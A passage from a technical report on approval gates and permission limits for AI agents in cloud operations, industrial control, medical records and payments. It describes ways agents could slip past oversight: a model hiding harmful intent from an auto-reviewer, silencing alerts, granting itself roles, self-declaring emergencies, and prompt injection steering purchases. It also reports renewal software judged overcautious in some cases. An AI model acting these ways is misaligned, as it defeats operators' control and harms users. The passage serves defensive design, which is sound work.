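The 8.9 comes from a summer test with planted commands, while the 40 comes from a March test of an earlier version of the classifier on employees' ordinary work. If the 10,000 requests were only those for which the agent now has to ask a person, the harmless ones would be harder to judge than the average tool call, and the classifier might block more of them. The last row is an even worse guide to ordinary work, because Ji and colleagues filled their test with borderline cases. An operator who wants a usable estimate has to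 label a sample of its own agent's requests and run the reviewer on them. The number of dangerous requests is also uncertain. If only one in 10,000 were dangerous, the classifier would have an 89% chance of catching it and would still make about 40 needless stops.

### What a person can contribute

The best argument for human approval is that the person who made the request knows what they meant. A user who asked an agent to cancel "my job" can recognise that a job number belongs to a colleague, and only that user can consent to losing work. Most of the classifier mistakes that Anthropic examined were about consent. The study of paid testers didn't give human reviewers this advantage, since they were looking after somebody else's code. It measured how well people stay alert, which is only part of reviewing well.

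Accountability is another reason. A company can ask an employee why she approved a payment, which gives her a reason to take care. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, quotes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, who checks every call himself when his agent works on live infrastructure: "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." But if an employee has 200 requests to approve before lunch, she is accountable for decisions she didn't really make, and that accountability does little to prevent harm.

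An automated reviewer doesn't tire, and it is fast enough to check actions that nobody has time to read. Users are also much less tempted to switch the checks off. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Auto mode compares well with ordinary users clicking through prompts, but Anthropic concedes in its March post that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for somebody who already reviews every action carefully. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

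OpenAI also warns that auto-review doesn't defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look routine or do damage inside the sandbox. A human reviewer who sees the same request could be deceived in the same way.

### Using both

The study suggests that very little would be gained from the simplest combination, in which a person checks everything the classifier allows. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers stopped only six of those, which would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943. People are more useful if they review fewer things, and different things from the classifier.

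Narrow permissions can remove many approval prompts without involving any reviewer. If Codex keeps asking to write to the same scratch folder, OpenAI recommends adding that folder to the sandbox rather than having the reviewer approve each request. Similarly, the refund agent's policy allows small refunds to the original card without review.

People can also review whole plans. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, explores and writes a plan, and it normally can't edit the source code until the user approves the plan. The user can send the plan back with comments, or approve it and either check each edit by hand or let auto mode review the individual actions. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

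That difference suggests that people engage with plans. A plan shows the goal and the method while both are still easy to change, whereas a single command may mean little out of context. But many of the rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since a developer may prefer another approach. Nobody has published a test of how often people notice a dangerous step planted in a plan. The agent may also depart from the plan later, so its actions still have to pass a gate, and high-risk ones need approval binding.

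For the shop, one plan might list 12 customers whose parcels the courier lost, with the amount and card for each refund. An employee could check the list once against the courier's report, and the gate could then block any refund that isn't on the list. She would probably check one list more carefully than 12 separate prompts.

A person should still review irreversible actions one at a time. In Claude Code, a user can write an "ask" rule that forces a prompt, even in auto mode, before actions such as publishing code. The rule matches the start of a command, so it can miss the same action written differently. For issuing a refund or deleting an account, it is safer to require approval in the gateway that holds the credential.

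Some of Anthropic's customers already divide the work this way. Kunsman's exception for live infrastructure is one example. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reviews his agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at the health technology company Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for publicity, so their satisfaction proves little, but their exceptions are sensible because each covers an action that is hard to take back.

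Cutting the number of prompts won't be enough by itself, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The remaining prompts should go to someone who knows the work, with the consequence written plainly, for example "this deletes 4,100 customer records and there is no backup". The shop could also copy Anthropic's method and occasionally insert a harmless fake request to find out how many its reviewers stop.

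## Cloud operations and industrial control

When a company's servers fail, waiting for an approval prolongs the outage, but a hasty change can make it worse. Cloud providers now sell agents that investigate such failures and can repair them. Factories and power plants face a similar tradeoff in controlling valves and motors, where a wrong command can injure someone.

### One outage from alarm to repair

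Suppose the shop's checkout stops working at 2 a.m. because somebody has deleted the network route that directs traffic from the shop's servers to its payment provider. Microsoft's training exercise *Optimizing Azure Reliability using Azure SRE Agent* divides fault handling into seven stages, which the table applies to the shop.

| Stage | What happens | Right the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Monitoring raises an alarm and starts the agent | To receive the alarm |
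| Investigate | The agent reads error logs, traffic figures, the list of routes and the record of recent changes | Read access |
| Explain | It reports that payments began to fail when the route disappeared | None |
| Propose | It drafts one change, which puts the route back | None |
| Approve | An engineer compares the draft with the evidence | None, because the engineer holds the right to approve |
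| Execute | The gate releases the change | To add this one route, for a few minutes |
| Verify | The agent checks that the route exists and that payments go through | Read access |

The agent needs to change the network at only one of the seven stages. Some agents also acknowledge the alarm, a write that is easy to overlook. If the agent marks an alarm as handled and then misdiagnoses the problem, the engineers may miss the outage.

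The last stage should test the service as well as the change. The checkout may still fail for another reason after the route is restored, so the shop could make a small test purchase and use its ordinary monitoring, independent of the agent, to confirm the recovery.

The agent also needs the right goal. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, warns that an agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts.

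### Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent is Microsoft's product for site reliability engineering (SRE), the job of keeping services running. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, the agent has a managed identity, an account whose credentials Azure looks after. The customer chooses which resource groups the agent covers and one of two permission levels. "Reader" is for diagnosis, and "Privileged" adds rights to change resources of the types found in those groups.

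Even at the Reader level, the agent always receives a role that lets it acknowledge and close alerts and change monitoring settings across the whole subscription, the unit in which a customer manages its Azure resources. *Read-Only Is a Trust Level, Not a Feeling*, a blog post from Permit, which sells authorisation software, puts changes to production alerting in its strictest tier, along with restarts and deletions. That seems right, because an agent could hide its own mistakes by silencing alerts.

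A separate setting, the run mode, controls whether the agent asks before acting. According to Microsoft's *Run modes*, only people with the product's administrator role can approve an action. The two settings combine as follows.

| Permission level | Run mode | What happens when the agent wants to restart a server |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Review | It asks an administrator to lend it their permissions |
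| Reader | Autonomous | The same |
| Privileged | Review | It asks an administrator for approval, then uses its own identity |
| Privileged | Autonomous | It restarts the server and reports afterwards |

A new agent starts in Review mode, but the mode set on a response plan or scheduled task overrides this, and both default to Autonomous. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents. If an operator writes an incident plan for live servers and leaves the default unchanged, a Privileged agent would make repairs without approval.

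Review mode covers only operations on Azure infrastructure, so the agent can send emails and post to Microsoft Teams without approval unless the operator adds a check on those tools.

Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switch to Autonomous for the patterns they consistently approve. Most faults recur too rarely in that time for a clean record to prove much, and consistent approval is weak evidence if the administrator approves nearly everything.

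In Microsoft's on-behalf-of flow, an agent borrows an administrator's permissions without holding standing write authority. One authorisation raises a Reader agent to its administrator's level of access. Microsoft says the agent returns to its own identity after the operation, but doesn't describe limiting the borrowed permissions to that operation. Permit's post recommends instead that a low-trust agent be restricted to diagnosis in production, even if the person who delegated the work could make the change.

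Whichever identity the agent uses, it can run any command in Azure's command-line tool that the identity's permissions allow. The examples in Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* include the command that assigns roles. An operator should make sure that the managed identity cannot grant permissions, or the agent could extend its own.

### AWS DevOps Agent

Until an update on 25 August 2026, AWS's equivalent, DevOps Agent, could only investigate. AWS tells customers to give it only the read-only permissions it needs for investigations. For Kubernetes clusters that AWS runs, AWS re:Post's *AWS DevOps Agent* describes a view-only policy that an administrator can revoke or limit to parts of the cluster.

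Takayama (2026) reports in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* that the new write actions stay off until an administrator registers a separate action role and turns on a setting. AWS's ready-made policy for that role allows every action on every resource, except in the services that manage accounts, identities and credentials, where it permits only a few lookups.

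The agent doesn't receive all of this at once. An operator must approve every change, and AWS then issues temporary credentials with a session policy, which covers only the approved operation and its resources. The credentials permit only what both policies allow:

effective permissions = action role ∩ session policy

If the operator approves adding a route, the agent cannot use its session credentials to stop a server, even though the role would permit it. According to the documentation Takayama quotes, the agent "composes" the session policy from a list of supported actions. This limit is firm only if ordinary software, not the model, composes the policy.

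The agent also refuses some operations even if the role permits them and the operator approves. It won't delete resources such as servers, databases or storage; AWS wants people to do that with their own credentials. It won't change permission boundaries, which cap what an account can do. It also won't pass a role to another service, because it could then start a server with more rights than its own and act through that server, as Hardy's user did through the compiler.

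| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS DevOps Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Resource groups that the customer selects | Accounts connected through read-only roles |
| Writing by default | Alerts and monitoring settings, and more at the Privileged level | None |
| Approval of a change | By an administrator, unless the plan or task is Autonomous | By an operator, every time |
| Credential for the change | The agent's identity or an administrator's permissions | Temporary credentials for the approved operation |
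| Refused even with approval | Whatever the identity in use cannot do | Also deletions, boundary changes, passing a role and unsupported actions |

AWS's arrangement is the safer of the two, mainly because each approval carries its own narrow credential, but it also blocks some legitimate repairs. Takayama, writing on the technical blog of the Japanese company Classmethod, tested it on two faults from an AWS demonstration kit. For the first, he deleted the firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent produced a repair plan but could not carry it out because adding such a rule was not on AWS's list of supported actions. The second fault was a missing network route. The agent asked for approval and added the route once he gave it, and the application recovered.

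The trial confirms that the approval step works and that the list can override a broad role. But both faults were staged, and Takayama didn't time the repairs or test what happens when the diagnosis is wrong, which is when the gate matters most.

### A gate inside Kubernetes

Each vendor's gate covers only that vendor's agent. If engineers also use Codex or their own scripts, neither product checks those changes. A gate at the target system can check them, and Kubernetes provides a place to add one.

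Every request to change a Kubernetes cluster's configuration goes to its API server. The server first checks who sent the request and whether that account may make this kind of change. Admission control then examines the content and can alter or refuse it. If the request passes, the server stores the new configuration for other components to carry out. The same steps apply whether the request came from an agent, an engineer's terminal or a deployment pipeline. Admission control doesn't examine ordinary reads, so it doesn't stop an agent from reading the cluster's state to diagnose a problem.

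OPA Gatekeeper is an add-on that applies Open Policy Agent's rules at this point. An administrator writes a template containing a rule in Rego, and a constraint that states which objects the rule covers and fills in its values. This rule limits how many copies of a program the shop's repair agent may request:

```rego
package agentreplicas

violation contains {"msg": msg} if {
    input.review.userInfo.username == "system:serviceaccount:ops:repair-agent"
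    input.review.object.spec.replicas > input.parameters.max
    msg := "The repair agent may not request this many copies."
}
```

With `max` set to 10, Gatekeeper refuses a request for 50 copies of the checkout program. But it allows anything no rule forbids, so the agent could still request zero copies, which would switch the checkout off. The constraint also has to cover every kind of request that can change the number of copies. The command `kubectl scale` sends a separate "Scale" object, which a constraint would miss if it covered only deployments, the objects that normally hold the number.

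Default deny is better set in the account's own permissions. A new Kubernetes account has no right to change the shop's programs, so the administrator can permit it to update two or three named deployments and use Gatekeeper to check the values.

The rule identifies the agent by its account name, so if the agent uses an engineer's login, Gatekeeper doesn't apply the agent's limits. Gatekeeper also doesn't check changes made outside Kubernetes, such as deleting the underlying machines through the cloud provider, so any credential that allows such changes needs its own gate.

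### When the checker is unreachable

The Kubernetes API server calls Gatekeeper over the network, and the `failurePolicy` setting determines what happens if no answer arrives in time. `Fail` makes the server reject the request, while `Ignore` lets the request proceed without Gatekeeper's check. Kubernetes defaults to `Fail`, but Gatekeeper's standard installation sets `Ignore`, so Gatekeeper fails open by default.

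That choice is sensible because `Fail` can prevent a cluster from repairing itself. When a machine breaks, Kubernetes creates new copies of the programs that ran on it, and Gatekeeper may have to check each creation request. If Gatekeeper was running on the broken machine, `Fail` may block those replacements and turn a fault in Gatekeeper into a wider outage.

`Ignore`, by contrast, removes the agent's limits during the kind of failure that prompts it to act. Gatekeeper's periodic audits report objects that break a rule, including any that got in while it was down, but they don't fix or remove those objects and can't restore deleted ones.

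Recent versions of Kubernetes can limit a check to requests from particular accounts, so the shop's administrator can add a second check set to `Fail` for the repair agent and keep `Ignore` for all other accounts. If Gatekeeper is down, the agent can't change anything, but engineers and the cluster's own repair mechanism still can. Kubernetes can also evaluate simple rules, such as limits on the number of copies, inside the API server, which removes the network call that might fail.

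### What the guidance for industrial plant recommends

Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and traffic signals. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published voluntary guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*.

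It places AI on the standard Purdue model, which divides a plant's systems into layers from sensors and motors (level 0) to business networks (levels 4 and 5). Narrow predictive models, such as one that recognises a failing bearing from its vibration, typically work in levels 0 to 3. Language models typically belong in levels 4 and 5, where they might work on data exported from the plant. CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can invent plausible but false information.

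They prefer that the plant push data out, so that the AI system has no lasting connection into the control network. A plant might copy its temperature and pressure readings every minute to a staging server, from which a one-way link carries them to the business network. An agent there can read a turbine's history and recommend maintenance, but it cannot send the turbine a command, even under prompt injection. This is a stronger limit than a read-only credential, because an agent that found a password in an old log file would still have no connection through which to use it.

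The exported data needs its own protection. Network diagrams and control logic stay useful to attackers for years, and a central collection of readings can help them plan more precise damage. A maintenance agent may need vibration readings but is unlikely to need the plant's wiring diagrams.

The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of concerns about safety and delay. Recommendations from a passive system can go through the plant's existing process for approving changes. Where AI does update the control logic, the agencies suggest safety thresholds, readings from other sensors and points at which a person can intervene. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

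The agencies state, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." In practice, this means documenting each party's role, including the suppliers', and logging the AI's actions under an identity distinct from any person's or machine's. Such a log is harder to keep when an agent acts with an engineer's permissions.

Newer guidance is stricter about agents in general. ASD's ACSC and its partners said in May 2026 that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They recommend separate "Reader" and "Actuator" roles, and a fresh permission check at each action, because an attacker can exploit an "allow" decision left over from start-up. They also advise requiring human approval where errors have serious consequences, "such as system resets, network egress or deletion of critical records", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. An agent that restarts production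 servers unattended goes against that advice. In a later sheet, the US National Security Agency called for continuous verification of users, devices and communications, and warned that AI brings new ways to attack a plant, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*.

### Actions without an undo and writes that come too late

In the cloud, an engineer can often restore an earlier configuration. In a plant, an operator can close a valve that an agent wrongly opened, but that doesn't remove the chemical that has already escaped into the river. Starting a conveyor while someone is repairing it may injure them, and stopping it won't undo the injury. A rule that classifies a command as reversible because an opposite command exists would put both plant actions in the wrong tier.

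Refusing or delaying a command can do harm too. Suppose a tank is 70% full and the level is rising by four percentage points a minute. It will overflow in seven and a half minutes. If an agent needs two minutes to recognise the problem, an operator takes five to approve the response, and the inlet valve takes one to close, the tank overflows. An approval can prevent harm only if:

analysis time + approval time + action time < time until harm

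Removing the approval would save the tank in this example, but it would leave safety to a language model. It's better to have conventional automation close the valve when the tank reaches a fixed level, without involving the agent or its gate. The agent can then work on slower questions, such as why the tank keeps filling too fast, where a five-minute wait does no harm.

Failing closed isn't always safe in a plant either, because when a gate refuses a command, the equipment keeps doing what it was doing, such as heating a vessel. CISA and its partners therefore want any process that uses AI to revert to traditional automation or manual control when the AI fails.

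If a plant lets an agent propose a physical action, the approval has to be bound to the state of the equipment. An operator might approve opening a valve while the pressure is below a stated limit. Ten minutes later the pressure may have risen, so the controller should read the sensor again just before it acts.

### What the wait costs, and who may skip it

For the shop, the cost of the gate is mostly the time it takes to wake an engineer. The wait is worthwhile if the expected loss it prevents is larger than the cost of the longer outage:

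q × r × L > c × t

Here q is the chance that the agent's proposed change is harmful, r is the chance that the reviewer stops a harmful change, L is the loss a harmful change would cause, c is the cost of the outage per minute, and t is the wait in minutes.

If the shop loses $300 a minute and the engineer takes 25 minutes to respond, waiting costs $7,500. For a change that could destroy data worth $500,000, with a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful changes, the gate is worth its cost if more than about 1.7% of such proposals are harmful. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, that threshold rises to 11%. A slow gate with an inattentive reviewer is therefore hard to justify. But if the change is a restart that would at worst add a minute of downtime, a 25-minute wait always costs more than the harm it could prevent.

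The shop's policy could therefore let the agent restart one of several identical servers without asking, perhaps at most once an hour so that it can't get stuck in a loop, but require approval before it changes a network or a database. The shop should also page the engineer when the alarm goes off instead of when the proposal is ready, so that she wakes up while the agent investigates. She still saves the time she would have spent on the diagnosis. This calculation doesn't apply to a plant where someone might be killed.

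Companies keep emergency access, often called a break-glass account, for times when an outage affects the gate itself or nobody with the right to approve can be reached. Only people should have this access, because an agent that can declare an emergency can exempt itself from the gate. A sample policy in a post by Permit shows how this might happen by accident. The policy refuses deletions and permission changes in production unless someone has declared an incident, but elsewhere in the post a medium-trust agent can open incident tickets. If opening a ticket counts as declaring an incident, the agent can lift that refusal itself, although the policy would still require a person's approval.

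The emergency credential must be stored where the agent can't read it, and must work even if the usual login system is down. Using it should alert other staff at once, and somebody should review afterwards how it was used. In Kubernetes, an administrator can remove Gatekeeper's registration if it is blocking every change. Kubernetes is designed not to submit that removal to Gatekeeper or any similar add-on, so Gatekeeper can't prevent it, and the agent's account must not have permission to do it. For Azure SRE Agent, the shop needs more than one administrator on call. They need work accounts because Microsoft doesn't let personal accounts authorise on-behalf-of requests.

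In a plant, emergency access means stop buttons and hand controls that work without the network, and staff who remember how to use them. CISA and its partners warn that relying on AI can erode those skills. Many operators may already lack the skills, or enough staff to run a plant by hand for long. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) reports a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. A plant in the other 85% shouldn't count on manual control as its fallback for an agent until it has practised operating that way.

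## Medical records, prescriptions and payments

Hospitals and finance departments separated preparing a change from authorising it long before AI agents existed. A nurse can prepare an order that takes effect only when a doctor signs it, and a clerk can enter a payment that a colleague must release. An agent can take over the preparation without gaining the authority to sign the order or release the payment.

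### Reading a record and writing to it

Many health record systems exchange data in FHIR, a format from the standards organisation HL7. FHIR divides a patient's record into resources, such as an Observation for a blood test result or a MedicationRequest for a prescription. A companion standard, SMART on FHIR, lets an app obtain a token for some of these resources. The token lists scopes, and each scope specifies whose records the app may use, which type of resource, and which operations. Each operation is a single letter: `c` for create, `r` for read, `u` for update, `d` for delete and `s` for search.

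One example scope in HL7's *SMART App Launch*, `patient/*.rs`, lets an app read and search everything about the current patient. Another, `user/*.cruds`, lets it read and write everything the logged-in user can access, which for a hospital doctor may be thousands of records. An agent that summarises a patient's history needs only the first scope, and often less. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide* shows how to narrow a scope to one category, such as laboratory results.

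The server has to interpret the letters strictly. An earlier version of the standard used the words `read` and `write`, and a server that parses scopes loosely might treat `.read` as `.rd`, which would add permission to delete. HL7 also tells servers to check each request in a batch separately, so an agent with a read scope can't get a write through by bundling it with reads.

Write access can also reveal data. Medplum, which makes health-record software, requires an app to have both read and update permission to change part of an entry, because the server's response discloses what the entry contained.

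Scopes alone don't separate a draft from a live order. A MedicationRequest has a status field, which can be "draft" or "active", and an app with permission to create one could set either. The hospital needs a rule, in the record system or in a gateway, that refuses any order from the agent unless its status is "draft". The agent also shouldn't have the `u` permission for prescriptions, or it could change the status to "active" itself. A doctor opens the draft, checks it and signs. The signature should cover the exact patient, drug and dose, and the system should ask for a new one if any of these changes or if a relevant test result arrives before the doctor signs.

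### How well agents retrieve and act

*MedAgentBench* (2025) tested language models in a simulated record system. Query tasks required the agent to retrieve information, such as a patient's latest test result, and action tasks required it to write something, such as an order. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded in 85.3% of query tasks and 54.0% of action tasks, or 69.7% overall. Gemini 1.5 Pro, however, did better on action tasks than on query tasks.

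The action score measures whether an agent asked for the right change. The researchers sent only the agents' read requests to the simulated system, because restarting it after each change would have taken about 90 seconds. They checked the write requests against hand-written rules instead.

Those results are now out of date. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, reports that GPT-4.1 completed 91% of tasks in a second version of the test, and 98% once the researchers gave it a memory. These figures combine queries and actions, but an overall rate of 98% leaves little room for a gap between the two. Current models are well ahead of GPT-4.1.

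Agents still struggle with longer tasks. *PhysicianBench* (2026) uses real patient records and tasks based on real consultations, and its scripts check what the agent did in the record system at 670 points. The best of 12 agents completed 46% of the tasks on the first attempt, and no open-source model exceeded 19%. These tasks are closer to a physician's work than MedAgentBench's, but the two sets differ too much for a direct comparison of results.

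The 2025 scores suggested letting retrieval run freely and requiring approval for every write. The newer scores support keeping approval for orders, but for a different reason. An agent now rarely fails to write a valid order when told exactly what to order. It is more likely to make a mistake earlier in a long task, perhaps by relying on an old test result, and then write a valid order for the wrong dose. A doctor who sees only the order can't catch that mistake, so the draft order should show the values it is based on, with their dates. Retrieval that runs without approval can still be unreliable. At the 2025 rate, about one answer in seven would have been wrong, and a doctor might have acted on it.

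Even a 2% failure rate would leave a clinic that places 500 orders a day with ten to correct each day. Saving a draft note for a clinician to edit could reasonably require only a notification, but an order for medicine should stay in the "ask first" tier.

### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether software can eventually renew prescriptions without prior approval. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend some state rules for a limited trial, and its first medical trial is with the company Doctronic. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure. Despite the title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025.

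A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their current medicine. The software compares the label with records from Surescripts, a network that collects data on dispensed prescriptions. The patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. If everything fits the guidelines, the software recommends renewing the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If not, it passes the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

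The list covers about 190 medicines, mostly for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Published counts vary slightly, and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives 192. The state has since removed two, flecainide (for irregular heartbeat) and butalbital (for headaches). The software is not allowed to renew controlled substances, start a new prescription or change a dose.

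According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list also excludes injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not strict, since the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memorandum calls kidney tests relevant, and chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug for which it proposes requiring a blood test.

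### What 250 reviewed renewals can establish

In the trial's first phase, a physician reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. In the second, the software sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and physicians review them afterwards. In the third, physicians review a sample, which the agreement sets at 5–10% of renewals each month.

The signed agreement ended the first phase after 250 patients, regardless of which medicines they took. With about 190 drugs on the list, that would have been an average of little more than one patient per drug. However, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported in January 2026, citing Politico, that physicians would review 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that each medication group now advances separately, once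 250 prescriptions in that group have been filled and the office has approved the move.

If 250 renewals contained no errors, the formula used earlier would put the 95% upper bound on the error rate at about 1.2%. But the rule counts filled prescriptions and doesn't require all of them to be error-free. The agreement lists how often physicians agree with the software as a benchmark, but sets no minimum rate.

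The groups may also be too broad. The drug list puts cetirizine, a common allergy tablet, in the same "Inflammation/Pain" class as prednisone, a steroid that can raise blood sugar and weaken bones. If the medication groups follow those classes, 250 good renewals of allergy tablets could end prior review for prednisone. The memorandum proposes separate limits for steroids, including regular physician visits for long-term users, which would help here. A separate threshold for each drug would be safer, but rarely used drugs might then never leave the first phase.

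The early results showed considerable problems. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports figures for the first five months, converted in the table to numbers per 100 requests.

| Software's decision | Physician's view | Of 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | About 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | About 6 |
| Pass to a physician | Agreed | About 19 |
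| Pass to a physician | Thought it overcautious | About 9 |

Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, they wanted something more, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician reviewed those cases, and at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals. The 97% figure is biased in the software's favor because the second physician saw only the cases the first had questioned, so the extra review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

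A disagreement isn't necessarily an error, since physicians also disagree with each other. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the software as often as with one another, and most disagreements carried mild risk. But the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small. The state has commissioned an independent evaluation.

The software may also change between the review and the renewals that follow. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had been overcautious about. This would help patients who need their medicine, but these cases are borderline, and the earlier reviews tested a more cautious version. The count of 250 should therefore restart after such a change. Fierce Healthcare also reports that the company will check only 10% of cases in the second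 phase, whereas the agreement requires physicians to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients.

### The dispute over the trial

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the trial immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after patients could use the system. It objected on medical grounds that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because somebody has to check whether the dose is still right and the drug still works. Without that check, the board argued, a patient may stay on a poor treatment for years.

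The state refused the next day, mainly because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That answers the safety concern well for the first phase, but the board's objection applies more strongly to later phases. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

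The sharpest disagreement is over how much patient information the software has. Surescripts records which medicines a pharmacy dispensed, but does not reliably include a patient's blood pressure, kidney function or hospital notes. The memorandum concedes that these matter most in long-term illness, which is what the trial covers. It still recommends encouraging patients, rather than requiring them, to share their full records or speak to a clinician. It argues that the drug list already leaves out the medicines for which full records matter most, that the trial should produce useful data, and that many ordinary renewals are based on no more information. Utah pharmacists, for example, may already give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own record. The memorandum also warns that a strict requirement would restrict access for people without a regular doctor, who might benefit most.

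The memorandum sets stricter rules for a few riskier drugs. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the software would have to ask about bleeding and refer the case to a physician if the patient reported any. Longer-term renewals of these drugs would also require current laboratory values on file, so patients who declined to share their records would have to supply the results another way.

About three months into the trial, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, and the office didn't yet have strong evidence of benefits. Physicians were reviewing every renewal at the time, so the lack of reports is weak evidence of how the software would perform alone.

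The first term ran until October 2026, and the office could extend it. That month Utah announced three more clinical trials, described in Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). One company, August AI, will handle refills much as Doctronic does. Another, Nolla Health, will let software prescribe acne treatments, so the software can start a medicine as well as continue one. Licensed clinicians will supervise these trials in phases too.

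### Reading an account and paying from it

European law treats reading a customer's bank account data and starting payments as separate services. The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), adopted in 2015, lets an outside company offer either one with the customer's consent. An account-information service may read balances and transactions in the accounts the customer has chosen. A payment-initiation service may ask the customer's bank to make a payment, but it may not hold the customer's money or change the amount or the payee. A company that only reads account data can operate under lighter rules than one that starts payments.

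PSD2 also requires strong customer authentication, which means proving identity in two independent ways, such as a password and a registered phone. For account information, the bank can let the service keep reading for up to 180 days before the customer must authenticate again. For an online payment, the law also requires a form of approval binding, in which the authentication is tied to one amount and one payee. The customer sees both before approving, and the authentication code becomes invalid if either changes.

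The rules allow exceptions that resemble permission tiers. A bank can skip strong authentication for online payments of up to €30, for payees the customer has listed as trusted, and for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee. Once the small payments reach a limit on either their total value or their number, the customer must authenticate again, which prevents an agent from emptying an account through many small payments.

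A new regulation and a third directive, PSD3, are due to replace PSD2. The European Commission proposed them in June 2023, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. The new rules apply only after a transition period, so PSD2 still governs these payments. The proposals keep the separation of the two services and the link to an amount and payee.

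### One person prepares, another releases

Tying approval to a payee doesn't help if the payee was wrong from the start. Suppose the online shop's agent reads a supplier's invoice for $18,000 on which a fraudster has replaced the account number. If the owner approves the payment shown on her screen, the authentication succeeds, but the money still goes to the fraudster.

Many companies guard against this with dual control, where one employee enters a payment and another releases it. The bank's software blocks the login that entered a payment from releasing it. An agent can easily take the first role, matching invoices to orders and preparing a list of payments, while an employee with a separate login releases them.

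The arrangement fails if the agent can use both logins. It is also much weaker if a second agent releases the payment, because two agents built on the same model may well accept the same forged invoice. Even two people provide little protection if the second looks only at the amount. The releaser should compare the account number with the one on file and, if it has changed, phone the supplier on a number the company already had. The agent must not be able to edit the file of supplier accounts, for the same reason that the refund agent couldn't edit the card recorded on an order.

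### Signed mandates for agents

When an agent shops for somebody, the merchant and the bank can't tell whether the customer wanted the purchase. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to address this, with support from dozens of payment and technology companies. AP2 uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the customer authorised that other parties can verify.

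The first published version of AP2 has three kinds of mandate. If the customer is present, the merchant signs the list of items and the price, and the customer signs the same list in a cart mandate. If the customer won't be present, they sign an intent mandate in advance, for example to buy two concert tickets for no more than $200 when sales open. The card network and the bank receive a payment mandate, which shows that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

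A cart mandate is safer than an intent mandate because it covers one exact purchase. An intent mandate is closer to a rule in a policy engine, and its safety depends on how tightly the customer wrote it. If it sets only a price limit, a prompt injection could steer the agent to a dishonest seller who charges just under the limit. The customer should also restrict which merchants the agent can buy from and set an expiry date. The signing key must be kept where the agent can't use it, such as on the customer's phone, or the agent could sign its own mandates.

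An intent mandate is also hard to reconcile with the European rules. If the customer doesn't yet know the final price or seller, they can't authenticate an exact amount and payee. The customer may have to approve the purchase again when the agent finds it, unless the law exempts that kind of payment.

### Liability, reversal and the time to check

| | Prescription renewal in Utah | Payment under PSD2 |
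|---|---|---|
| Who answers for a mistake | The company and the named physician, if the patient brings a claim | The bank, if the customer didn't authorise the payment |
| What can be reversed | The renewal, until the patient takes the medicine | Some card payments, but rarely a completed bank transfer |
| What the approver can check | The patient's answers and dispensing record, often without test results | The amount, the payee and any records the company keeps |

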